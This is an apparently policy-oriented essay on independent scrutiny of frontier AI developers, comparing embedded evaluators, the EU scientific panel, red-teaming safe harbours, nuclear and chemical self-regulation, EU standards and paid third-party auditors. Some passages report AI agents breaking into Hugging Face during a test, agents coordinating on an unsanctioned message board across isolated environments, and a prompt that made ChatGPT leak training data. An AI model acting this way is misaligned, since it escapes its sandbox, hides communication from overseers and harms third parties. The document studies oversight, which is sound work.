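Outside experts now examine frontier AI developers in several ways. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel that can warn the European Commission about a dangerous model. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated an incident at OpenAI in August 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun letting evaluators work inside their offices. Many other researchers test models without being invited by the developers.

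| | Who sets the questions | Who chooses the experts | Who pays | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 166 review** | FCA | Usually the firm, with FCA approval | The firm | FCA and the firm |
| **EU scientific panel** | The panel or the Commission | Commission | Commission | Commission |
| **METR's incident investigation** | METR, within a period OpenAI defined | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | METR | The public, after redactions |
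| **Embedded evaluators** | Evaluator and developer, by negotiation | Developer | The evaluator's funders or the developer | The developer, and the public after redactions |
| **Unsolicited research** | Researcher | Nobody | The researcher's employer or funder | The developer, the public or both |

The FCA and the Commission can order a firm to change what it does. In the other three cases, the developer decides how to respond.

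### The European panel

The Commission selects the members of the scientific panel for their expertise, and the AI Act requires them to be independent of AI providers. Their strongest power is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office, which is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel can send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's test for systemic risk. Developers of models that meet this test have heavier duties.

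An alert allows the Commission to investigate but does not oblige it to. The Commission can demand documents, interview the developer or evaluate the model, and it can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power in August 2026 to impose these fines on developers of general-purpose models.

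An evaluation of this kind resembles a section 166 review, except that the company does not choose the expert. The alert has no close equivalent in British finance, because the experts can raise a question that the regulator never asked. It is hard for them to find out enough to do so, because panel membership gives them no right to enter a developer's offices. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but it has to justify the request, and until the developer answers, the panel may have to work from published research, leaks and other people's tests.

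### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. In response, METR urged developers to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reported that METR wanted independent researchers to run, or at least review, these investigations.

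OpenAI then let two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and the contractor, Ryan Greenblatt, summarised them in a post of the same title. The team investigated the period from 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined, and found that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board (Greenblatt, 2026).

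OpenAI could redact the report. METR stated on the report's first page that, apart from the redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers still cannot check the missing material, but they know how much METR thought it mattered.

Six days is a short time to study a week of activity by more than a thousand agents. The choice of period is a more serious limit, because a company that defines the incident also decides which earlier warnings fall outside it. The team set out to explain how the agents behaved. A regulator would also want to know whether OpenAI's managers should have seen the danger coming.

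Nobody had a duty to act on the findings. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited the incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is unclear how far the attorney general relied on METR's work. Air accident investigators in the United States do not need an invitation, because federal law lets them demand evidence whether or not the airline agrees.

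### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

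Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed an open letter about what such a promise should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. It says evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects critical interests such as security and privacy. The developer should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. The letter also asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

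Anthropic has come closer to these terms. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

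Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, which is in the highest of three planned tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in that tier with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The approval requirement lets Anthropic keep a bad result from the public, so SecureBio's position is much closer to a consultant's than METR's is.

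OpenAI took until 16 November to sign agreements with four organisations. ITPro describes what each will do. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

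Apollo's terms give its researchers much less access than an employee has. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unflattering.

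OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell its readers that it refused.

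These rules would discourage the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. An engineer who thinks a safety test was rigged would have to tell their employer about talking to the evaluator. OpenAI staff already had reason to be nervous, because the company had fired three employees who worked on safety some weeks earlier. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report.

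One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". In a statement to NPR, OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff. By the end of November, Anthropic had largely kept its pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI had started a useful pilot that did not match Altman's promise.

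Even when a company gives outside researchers generous access, the public may see little of the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

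Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and add to the danger METR was worried about. In the same statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the study was separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge. He may well be right about the danger of publishing, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous.

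### Researchers without an invitation

Outside researchers can test a public model without a contract, and the developer cannot choose what they study. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word forever, sometimes began reproducing its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and waited 90 days before publishing to give the company time to fix the problem. AI researchers have borrowed this practice, called flaw disclosure, from computer security.

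Researchers risk breaking a developer's rules by testing its model. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon types the same words as someone who wants to build one. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, looked at the policies of seven AI companies and argued that rules against such requests discourage good research. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) Researchers feared that a company would close their accounts or sue them.

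Longpre and colleagues asked developers to commit to two safe harbours. The legal one would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed the developer's disclosure rules. The technical one would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts. Some companies already ran access programmes for researchers, but a company that picks the participants can favour friendly ones. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants, and that people whose accounts had been closed be able to appeal.

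Developers worry that criminals would call themselves researchers. The proposal handles this well for lawsuits, because the protection depends on what a person did. Somebody who sells a method for defeating a model's safeguards has not followed the disclosure rules, so the company can still sue. Protecting accounts from being blocked is harder, because a company has to decide within minutes whether to block a suspicious user, and if the model does give out instructions for a weapon, the harm may be done before anyone reads a disclosure report. Vetting people in advance helps, but someone could steal a vetted researcher's account, so the most dangerous tests probably need a controlled setting as well.

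A company's promise also does not bind prosecutors. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal law on computer crime. It is less clear whether that policy covers someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or bad medical advice.

A year later, Longpre and a larger group addressed what should happen after a researcher finds a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a standard flaw report that records the system, the faulty behaviour, how to reproduce it and which policy it seems to break. It also recommends that developers run disclosure programmes that cover much more than security bugs and include legal safe harbours. Its most original proposal is a shared centre that would send each report to every affected company, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on competitors'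 models too.

A centre like this could also help the European panel, whose members need evidence before they can send an alert. But safe harbours protect only tests that outsiders can run, and do not give them access to training records or unreleased models, where METR and Apollo have an advantage.

### Who counts as independent?

Few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for AI companies or know people who do. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

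METR has nevertheless published criticism of its hosts. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. In November, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). These criticisms are better evidence of independence than a declaration of interests, but they do not show how METR would behave if a finding threatened to stop a profitable product.

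Barring everyone who has worked at a frontier developer would exclude many of the people best able to spot a misleading test. Unlike a past job, shares give them a continuing reason to want the company to do well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Shares in a private company can be difficult to sell, so some experts may have to assess their former employer's competitors instead. They would still have a conflict of interest, since bad news about a competitor could raise the value of their shares.

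The evaluator's organisation can also have financial ties to the company it examines. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That appears to break the open letter's condition about other significant business. An evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it examines also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

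Evaluators who work inside a company also face the pressure that Ayres and Braithwaite described between inspectors and factory managers. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors answer to a public authority, but they can still become too close to the banks. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its staff deferred too much to the banks. Rotating evaluators would help, but there are few of them. One organisation, METR, is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and is also investigating incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems.

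Section 166 suggests a way to manage some of these ties. British firms usually choose their own skilled person, but the FCA approves the choice, sets the questions and reads the report. An AI regulator with the same powers could read the evidence that Anthropic hid from the public and ask a second evaluator to check METR's reasoning. It could also stop a developer from ending an evaluator's access because of an awkward finding.

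A confidential report to a regulator would not be enough, because AI evaluation has fewer settled methods than accountancy. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the Hugging Face incident, argues for publishing the evidence. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to rely on experts' private judgement, and that good standards cannot develop that way. The regulator would therefore need power to overrule redactions when the public value of the evidence outweighed the risk of helping a competitor.

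## Professional bodies, industry bodies and standards organisations

METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio each had to negotiate with an AI developer over what they could see and publish. A collective body can replace separate negotiations like these with common rules. Professional bodies set rules for individuals, such as actuaries, and trade associations set them for companies. Standards organisations write technical rules that companies can follow whether or not they are members.

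A collective body can turn away applicants who lack the right training or have a bad record. It can also publish a code of conduct and have members inspect one another. Peer inspection helps because an experienced plant operator may notice things that a government inspector misses. As a last resort, the body can expel a member. Expulsion is severe where the law reserves the work for people on a register, as it does for doctors, but a company expelled from a trade association may lose only the use of a logo and access to some useful meetings.

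Members also have a reason to care about each other's conduct. Michael Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a whole industry often suffers when companies fail to control themselves. This encourages companies to cooperate, but cooperation is still difficult. Badly run companies have the most to gain from joining a respected scheme (adverse selection), and once inside they may make less effort because outsiders cannot tell (moral hazard). Other companies may benefit from the industry's better reputation without helping to improve it (free riding).

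### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear companies responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced operators to inspect its members' plants. Joseph Rees drew on well over 100 interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which found that safety practices had been appalling before the accident and that INPO became a powerful force for change.

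The companies were "hostages" because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. They also shared financial risk, because the Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor owner to contribute to compensation if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that owners grasped this only after Three Mile Island. He also argues that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance, which would mean that membership was not voluntary in practice.

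INPO could also turn to a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

Rees's interviews help explain how INPO pressured plants, but they cannot show how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC was tightening its own rules in the same years. Every company that ran an American nuclear plant joined INPO, so Rees had no non-members to compare with members.

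The NRC was not always vigilant either. In 1996 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* that the NRC had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made. INPO's members may have worried less about routine inspections than about what the NRC would do after a scandal. The NRC and INPO still work closely together, and jointly prepared the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). This gives the NRC access to INPO's expertise, but capture can develop in a long relationship like this.

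### Chemical companies that marked their own work

The American chemical industry also had a bad reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and polls suggested that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that such codes have appeared only in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe.

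The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care code in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but could decide by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and nobody outside the company had to check the assessment. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

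King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the annual reports on toxic chemical releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

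King and Lenox weighted each chemical release by its toxicity. They divided the pounds released by the size of the accidental spill that triggers emergency action under federal law, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus the prediction, and a company counted as improving if the average score of its plants fell.

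Companies that were dirtier than others in the same line of business were more likely to join Responsible Care, as were large companies and those with well-known names. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 the pace of reduction increased only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards non-members.

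The finding that members did no better than non-members is more secure than the finding that they did worse. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relied entirely on companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and most members had belonged from the start. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them appear to pollute more.

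Later research that accounted for companies choosing whether to join also found no reduction in pollution. In several of its estimates, toxicity-weighted air pollution from members' plants, adjusted for output, rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to other plants. That is a large gap, since the average plant was cutting this pollution by 6 per cent a year.

These findings do not describe the current Responsible Care programme, because the association began to require outside certification in the 2000s. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the research he did with Lenox for helping to improve the programme.

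### When members police each other

King and Lenox mention several differences that may explain INPO's success. It had fewer members, regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC could punish a company that ignored its peers. Two cases cannot show which of these mattered most, especially since researchers studied them so differently. But the contrast suggests that a collective body needs a credible threat of government punishment behind it, members whose performance outsiders can see, and real power to exclude members.

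The chemical companies did face public anger, but a trade association can respond by improving its image instead of its members' conduct. That response is less likely to satisfy a regulator that can close a plant.

A poor performer cannot use the industry's logo to hide its record if outsiders can see how each company is doing. The chemical association's former president had invited people to "track us" instead of trusting the industry. Campaigners accepted the invitation in PIRG's *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998), telephoning 187 member facilities in 25 states to ask seven basic questions. At 72 of them, nobody was available to answer. King and Lenox could compare companies only because federal law required all of them to report their emissions.

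Excluding a member is awkward for a trade association, partly because competition law restricts how far rivals can punish one another. King and Lenox therefore suggest that "informed outsiders", perhaps public regulators or independent certifiers, should impose the penalties. In *Policing Pollution* (1994), Neil Gunningham, co-author of *Smart Regulation*, had already identified weaknesses in Responsible Care and argued that a different approach would control the industry's pollution more effectively.

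### Two forums for frontier AI

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum can ask new members to show a commitment to safety. It also helps members share information about threats and writes reports on good practice.

A report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum (2025) explains that outsiders can confirm a developer's test results, check them with independent methods or supply expertise the developer lacks. The report describes what member companies do "where appropriate", which leaves each company to judge when an assessment is needed. Responsible Care gave chemical companies similar freedom over waste.

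The Frontier Model Forum's reports may influence companies and regulators outside the Forum. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) advised America's National Institute of Standards and Technology to write separate guidance on testing advanced general-purpose AI, and recommended the Forum's own reports as a source. If the institute agrees, reports describing what leading companies already do could become the standard by which others judge those companies.

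Forum members have some of the shared exposure that nuclear companies had, because a disaster at one developer could bring strict laws for all of them. But they compete much harder than the nuclear companies did, and outsiders have no public record they can use to compare members' safety the way King and Lenox compared emissions. Developers also do not need the Forum's approval to train or sell a model, so an expelled company could continue its work, although it would be embarrassed and lose access to shared information.

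The AI Evaluator Forum, which published the open letter on embedded evaluators, represents the organisations that do the testing. Its launch notice, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, promised a new standard for independent evaluations and listed speakers from organisations including METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for evaluators' access, independence and transparency. Members can criticise an evaluator that falsely claims to follow AEF-1, but they cannot make a developer accept the standard's terms.

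Evaluators could have more influence by acting together. If every capable evaluator refused to work on poor terms, a developer would have to offer better ones or do without outside tests. Such a boycott would be hard to sustain. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many evaluators are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

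SecureBio sent a speaker to the launch but later started work in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, so developers can still offer different terms to each evaluator. A law that recognised only evaluations meeting AEF-1 would give the standard legal force, which its members cannot give it.

### Making AI auditing a profession

Some of the people who check AI systems want to form a profession, with shared qualifications and discipline. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) examines this idea and describes the field as fragmented and its efforts as largely ad hoc.

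Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, has suggested that professional associations could vet applicants, publish ethical standards and a list of members, investigate complaints and strike off members who break the rules. Members might also agree in advance to let the association see their clients' information when it checks their work. Without such an agreement, an auditor accused of missing a danger could refuse to show the evidence because it was confidential.

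A professional association can expel an AI auditor, but the auditor can usually keep working because few laws reserve the work for members. A developer that wanted a lenient report might even prefer an auditor who isn't bound by a professional code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by government. Auditors could lose their accreditation under this scheme, but that would matter only if governments, insurers or customers refused to rely on unaccredited auditors.

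The lack of settled methods would also make it harder to discipline auditors. A panel could decide fairly easily whether an auditor had hidden a conflict of interest, but would struggle to decide whether the auditor should have discovered a dangerous capability.

### How European standards gain legal force

European standards bodies have a stronger position than any of these AI groups. Kutscher (2025) explains in *The EU AI Act* that since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, EU product laws have been able to state basic requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act follows this pattern for high-risk systems, requiring them, for example, to be suitably accurate but not specifying how a company should measure accuracy.

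The European Commission sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies. Experts then write the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the Act, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Once listed, it is a harmonised standard with legal effect.

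A company that follows a listed standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method but must justify it. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, expect most companies to follow the standards because alternatives add cost and legal uncertainty. Most providers of high-risk systems will also check their own compliance, so the standard may be the only detailed test written outside the company.

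These standards are late. A working document from the Council of the EU shows that the Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The Commission then issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, when the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the work, which they announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that the two bodies cut the number of stages before publication and planned a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus.

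The two organisations were then aiming for the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. The Commission will then need time for its review. The EU has postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. Even if the first standards arrive on time and pass review quickly, companies will have less than a year to apply them before December 2027.

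### Who writes the standards

Hundreds of experts take part in JTC 21. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and says that building consensus among so many people is one cause of the delay. Berendt and colleagues report that, despite this diversity, wealthy companies do most to shape the technical work, while civil society groups and academics are too few and often attend only as observers. Rotem Medzini, who interviewed people working in EU assurance systems for *Understanding Regulatory Intermediaries*, also found that the high cost of taking part hurts weaker participants.

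The AI Act does little to correct this. It requires participants to "seek" balanced representation but does not make balance a condition of a valid standard. The Commission must consult an advisory forum that includes civil society before it requests standards, but this rule did not apply to the 2023 request, which the Commission sent before the Act was in force.

Critics argue that the arrangement moves public choices to private bodies. An AI standard might, for instance, affect how much discrimination people have to tolerate from a hiring system. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a harmonised standard. Berendt and colleagues quote the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who wrote in 2021 that standardisation is "arguably where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur".

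A technical standard for medical devices addressed a political question. EU law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and the international standard on risk management let them consider cost when deciding how far that was. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how the Commission objected in 2010 and a new European edition then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risk. One consultancy told clients that if they wanted to consider costs, they should do so in a separate document.

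The Commission overruled the standard, so private bodies do not always make the final decision. But its rule was unclear enough to encourage evasion. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that decisions about acceptable risk depend on values, and that regulators and the people affected should help make those decisions.

Defenders of the system reply that legislators lack the technical knowledge to write these standards themselves. Few politicians know how to test a hiring system for bias or what its logs should record. Kutscher adds that standards have remained important in technology partly because standards bodies can work faster than legislatures.

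JTC 21's slow progress weakens the argument that standards bodies work faster than legislatures. The AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to law, while JTC 21's standards for it will have taken more than three and a half years if they appear at the end of 2026. The argument that standards bodies have more expertise is stronger, but experts can design a test without also deciding what result is acceptable. For example, JTC 21 could specify how to compare a hiring system's error rates for men and women, and the EU's elected institutions could set the largest gap that the law allows.

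The Commission can refuse to list a standard that reflects a poor choice of this kind, but the delay makes refusing harder because companies are waiting for guidance. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might offer temporary alternatives if standards were late or incomplete. Having an alternative ready would make it much easier for the Commission to reject a poor standard.

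## Auditors paid by the firms they check

Governments often require a company to hire a private auditor, who checks whether the company meets a standard. McAllister (2012), in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, argues that regulators should use this arrangement more widely, as long as they also regulate the auditors.

### How third-party verification works

The European Union's carbon market is one of the largest examples. When McAllister wrote, it covered carbon dioxide from more than 11,000 industrial sites in thirty countries. The process has six steps:

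1. The law sets a rule. Each site must report its emissions every year.
2. A public authority, or a body it recognises, accredits auditors as competent to check these reports. The carbon market calls them verifiers.
3. The site's operator chooses an accredited verifier, signs a contract with it and pays its fee.
4. The verifier examines the operator's data and may visit the site.
5. The verifier writes a report on whether the emissions figures are free of serious errors. An error counts as serious if it exceeds 2 or 5 per cent, depending on the type of site.
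6. The operator sends the verifier's opinion to the national regulator, which can investigate further and punish violations.

The regulator gets far more inspection done than it could carry out itself. For example, the FDA's shortage of inspectors would matter less if every food importer had to hire an auditor, because the number of audits would grow with the number of importers rather than with the agency's budget.

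Many of these auditors already have the skills the regulator needs. Marine insurers hired private inspectors in the 1800s to check that ships were seaworthy, and companies now commission audits for their own purposes too. McAllister also expects managers to speak more openly to a private auditor, who cannot fine them, than to a government inspector.

American agencies have used the method for a wide range of products. *Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister, 2014) examines eight programmes at six federal agencies, covering goods such as children's products, medical devices and organic food. In six of them, a company that wanted to show it met the standard had to hire a third party.

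The third step is weak because the company picks and pays its own auditor. A company that dislikes an honest report can hire a different auditor the next year, and other companies may hear which auditors are lenient. Accountants who depended on their clients in this way contributed to the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001, and credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when the companies they rate pay them.

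Some schemes make the conflict worse. Massachusetts requires the owners of contaminated land to hire a licensed professional, who decides whether a clean-up meets the state's standards. The same professional often does much of the cleaning, and so certifies their own work.

### When lying pays

In a simple model, an auditor who finds a violation can either report it or hide it. By hiding it, the auditor keeps future business worth B, from this company and from others that want a lenient auditor. The regulator catches an auditor who hides a violation with probability q, and the auditor then loses L, which includes any fine and the value of its licence. The expected loss from hiding the violation is qL, so the auditor does better financially by reporting it when qL is greater than B.

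In an invented example, B is $30,000 and L is $100,000. If the regulator catches only 2 per cent of false reports, lying costs the auditor $2,000 on average, so the auditor gains an average of $28,000 by hiding the violation.

The regulator could lower B by assigning auditors to companies at random, because a company then could not reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. B might fall to $5,000. It would not fall to zero, because the company could still offer a bribe and the auditor could still save money by inventing its measurements.

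In a back-check, a second inspector repeats some of the auditor's measurements without warning. This raises q, the chance of catching a false measurement. If the inspector repeats one measurement in five and always recognises a false one, q rises to 20 per cent.

| | Gain from lying (B) | Chance of detection (q) | Expected cost of lying (qL) | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No reform** | $30,000 | 2% | $2,000 | Lying |
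| **Random assignment only** | $5,000 | 2% | $2,000 | Lying |
| **Back-checks only** | $30,000 | 20% | $20,000 | Lying |
| **Both** | $5,000 | 20% | $20,000 | Honesty |

With these numbers, the auditor becomes honest only if the regulator makes both changes. But if B started at $15,000, for example, back-checks alone would be enough.

Heavier penalties require no extra inspectors, but if q stays at 2 per cent and B at $30,000, L would have to exceed $1.5 million, and a small audit firm may not have that much to lose. Under American food law, an auditor loses its accreditation if it certifies food that is later linked to an outbreak of illness. This penalty is severe, but q remains low because most violations never cause an outbreak that anyone traces to its source.

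Paying auditors more can also raise L, because they then lose more income if they lose their licence. But unless they face a real chance of being caught, they can take the higher fee and keep lying.

### An experiment with 473 factories

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of this kind in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They ran a two-year experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants.

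Gujarat's High Court introduced private environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three different seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the Board.

The rules looked strict. Every audit team needed members with suitable degrees, and no team could audit more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. If a plant submitted no audit, the Board could close it and cut off its water and electricity.

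Hardly anyone trusted the audits. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants outside the reform that disclosed the price reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. The Board thought the reports were inaccurate, so it gave them only a cursory review.

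The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants that needed these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Most of the plants made textiles. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the usual arrangement as a control group.

| | Usual arrangement | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of auditor** | The plant chooses | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
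| **Payment** | The plant pays a price it negotiates | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| **Back-checks** | None | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings |
| **Pay for accuracy** | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, in the second year only |

The colleges usually visited each plant about ten days after the auditor and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that back-checks could happen but not when. The colleges also audited plants themselves, but only those in a more polluting class, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.

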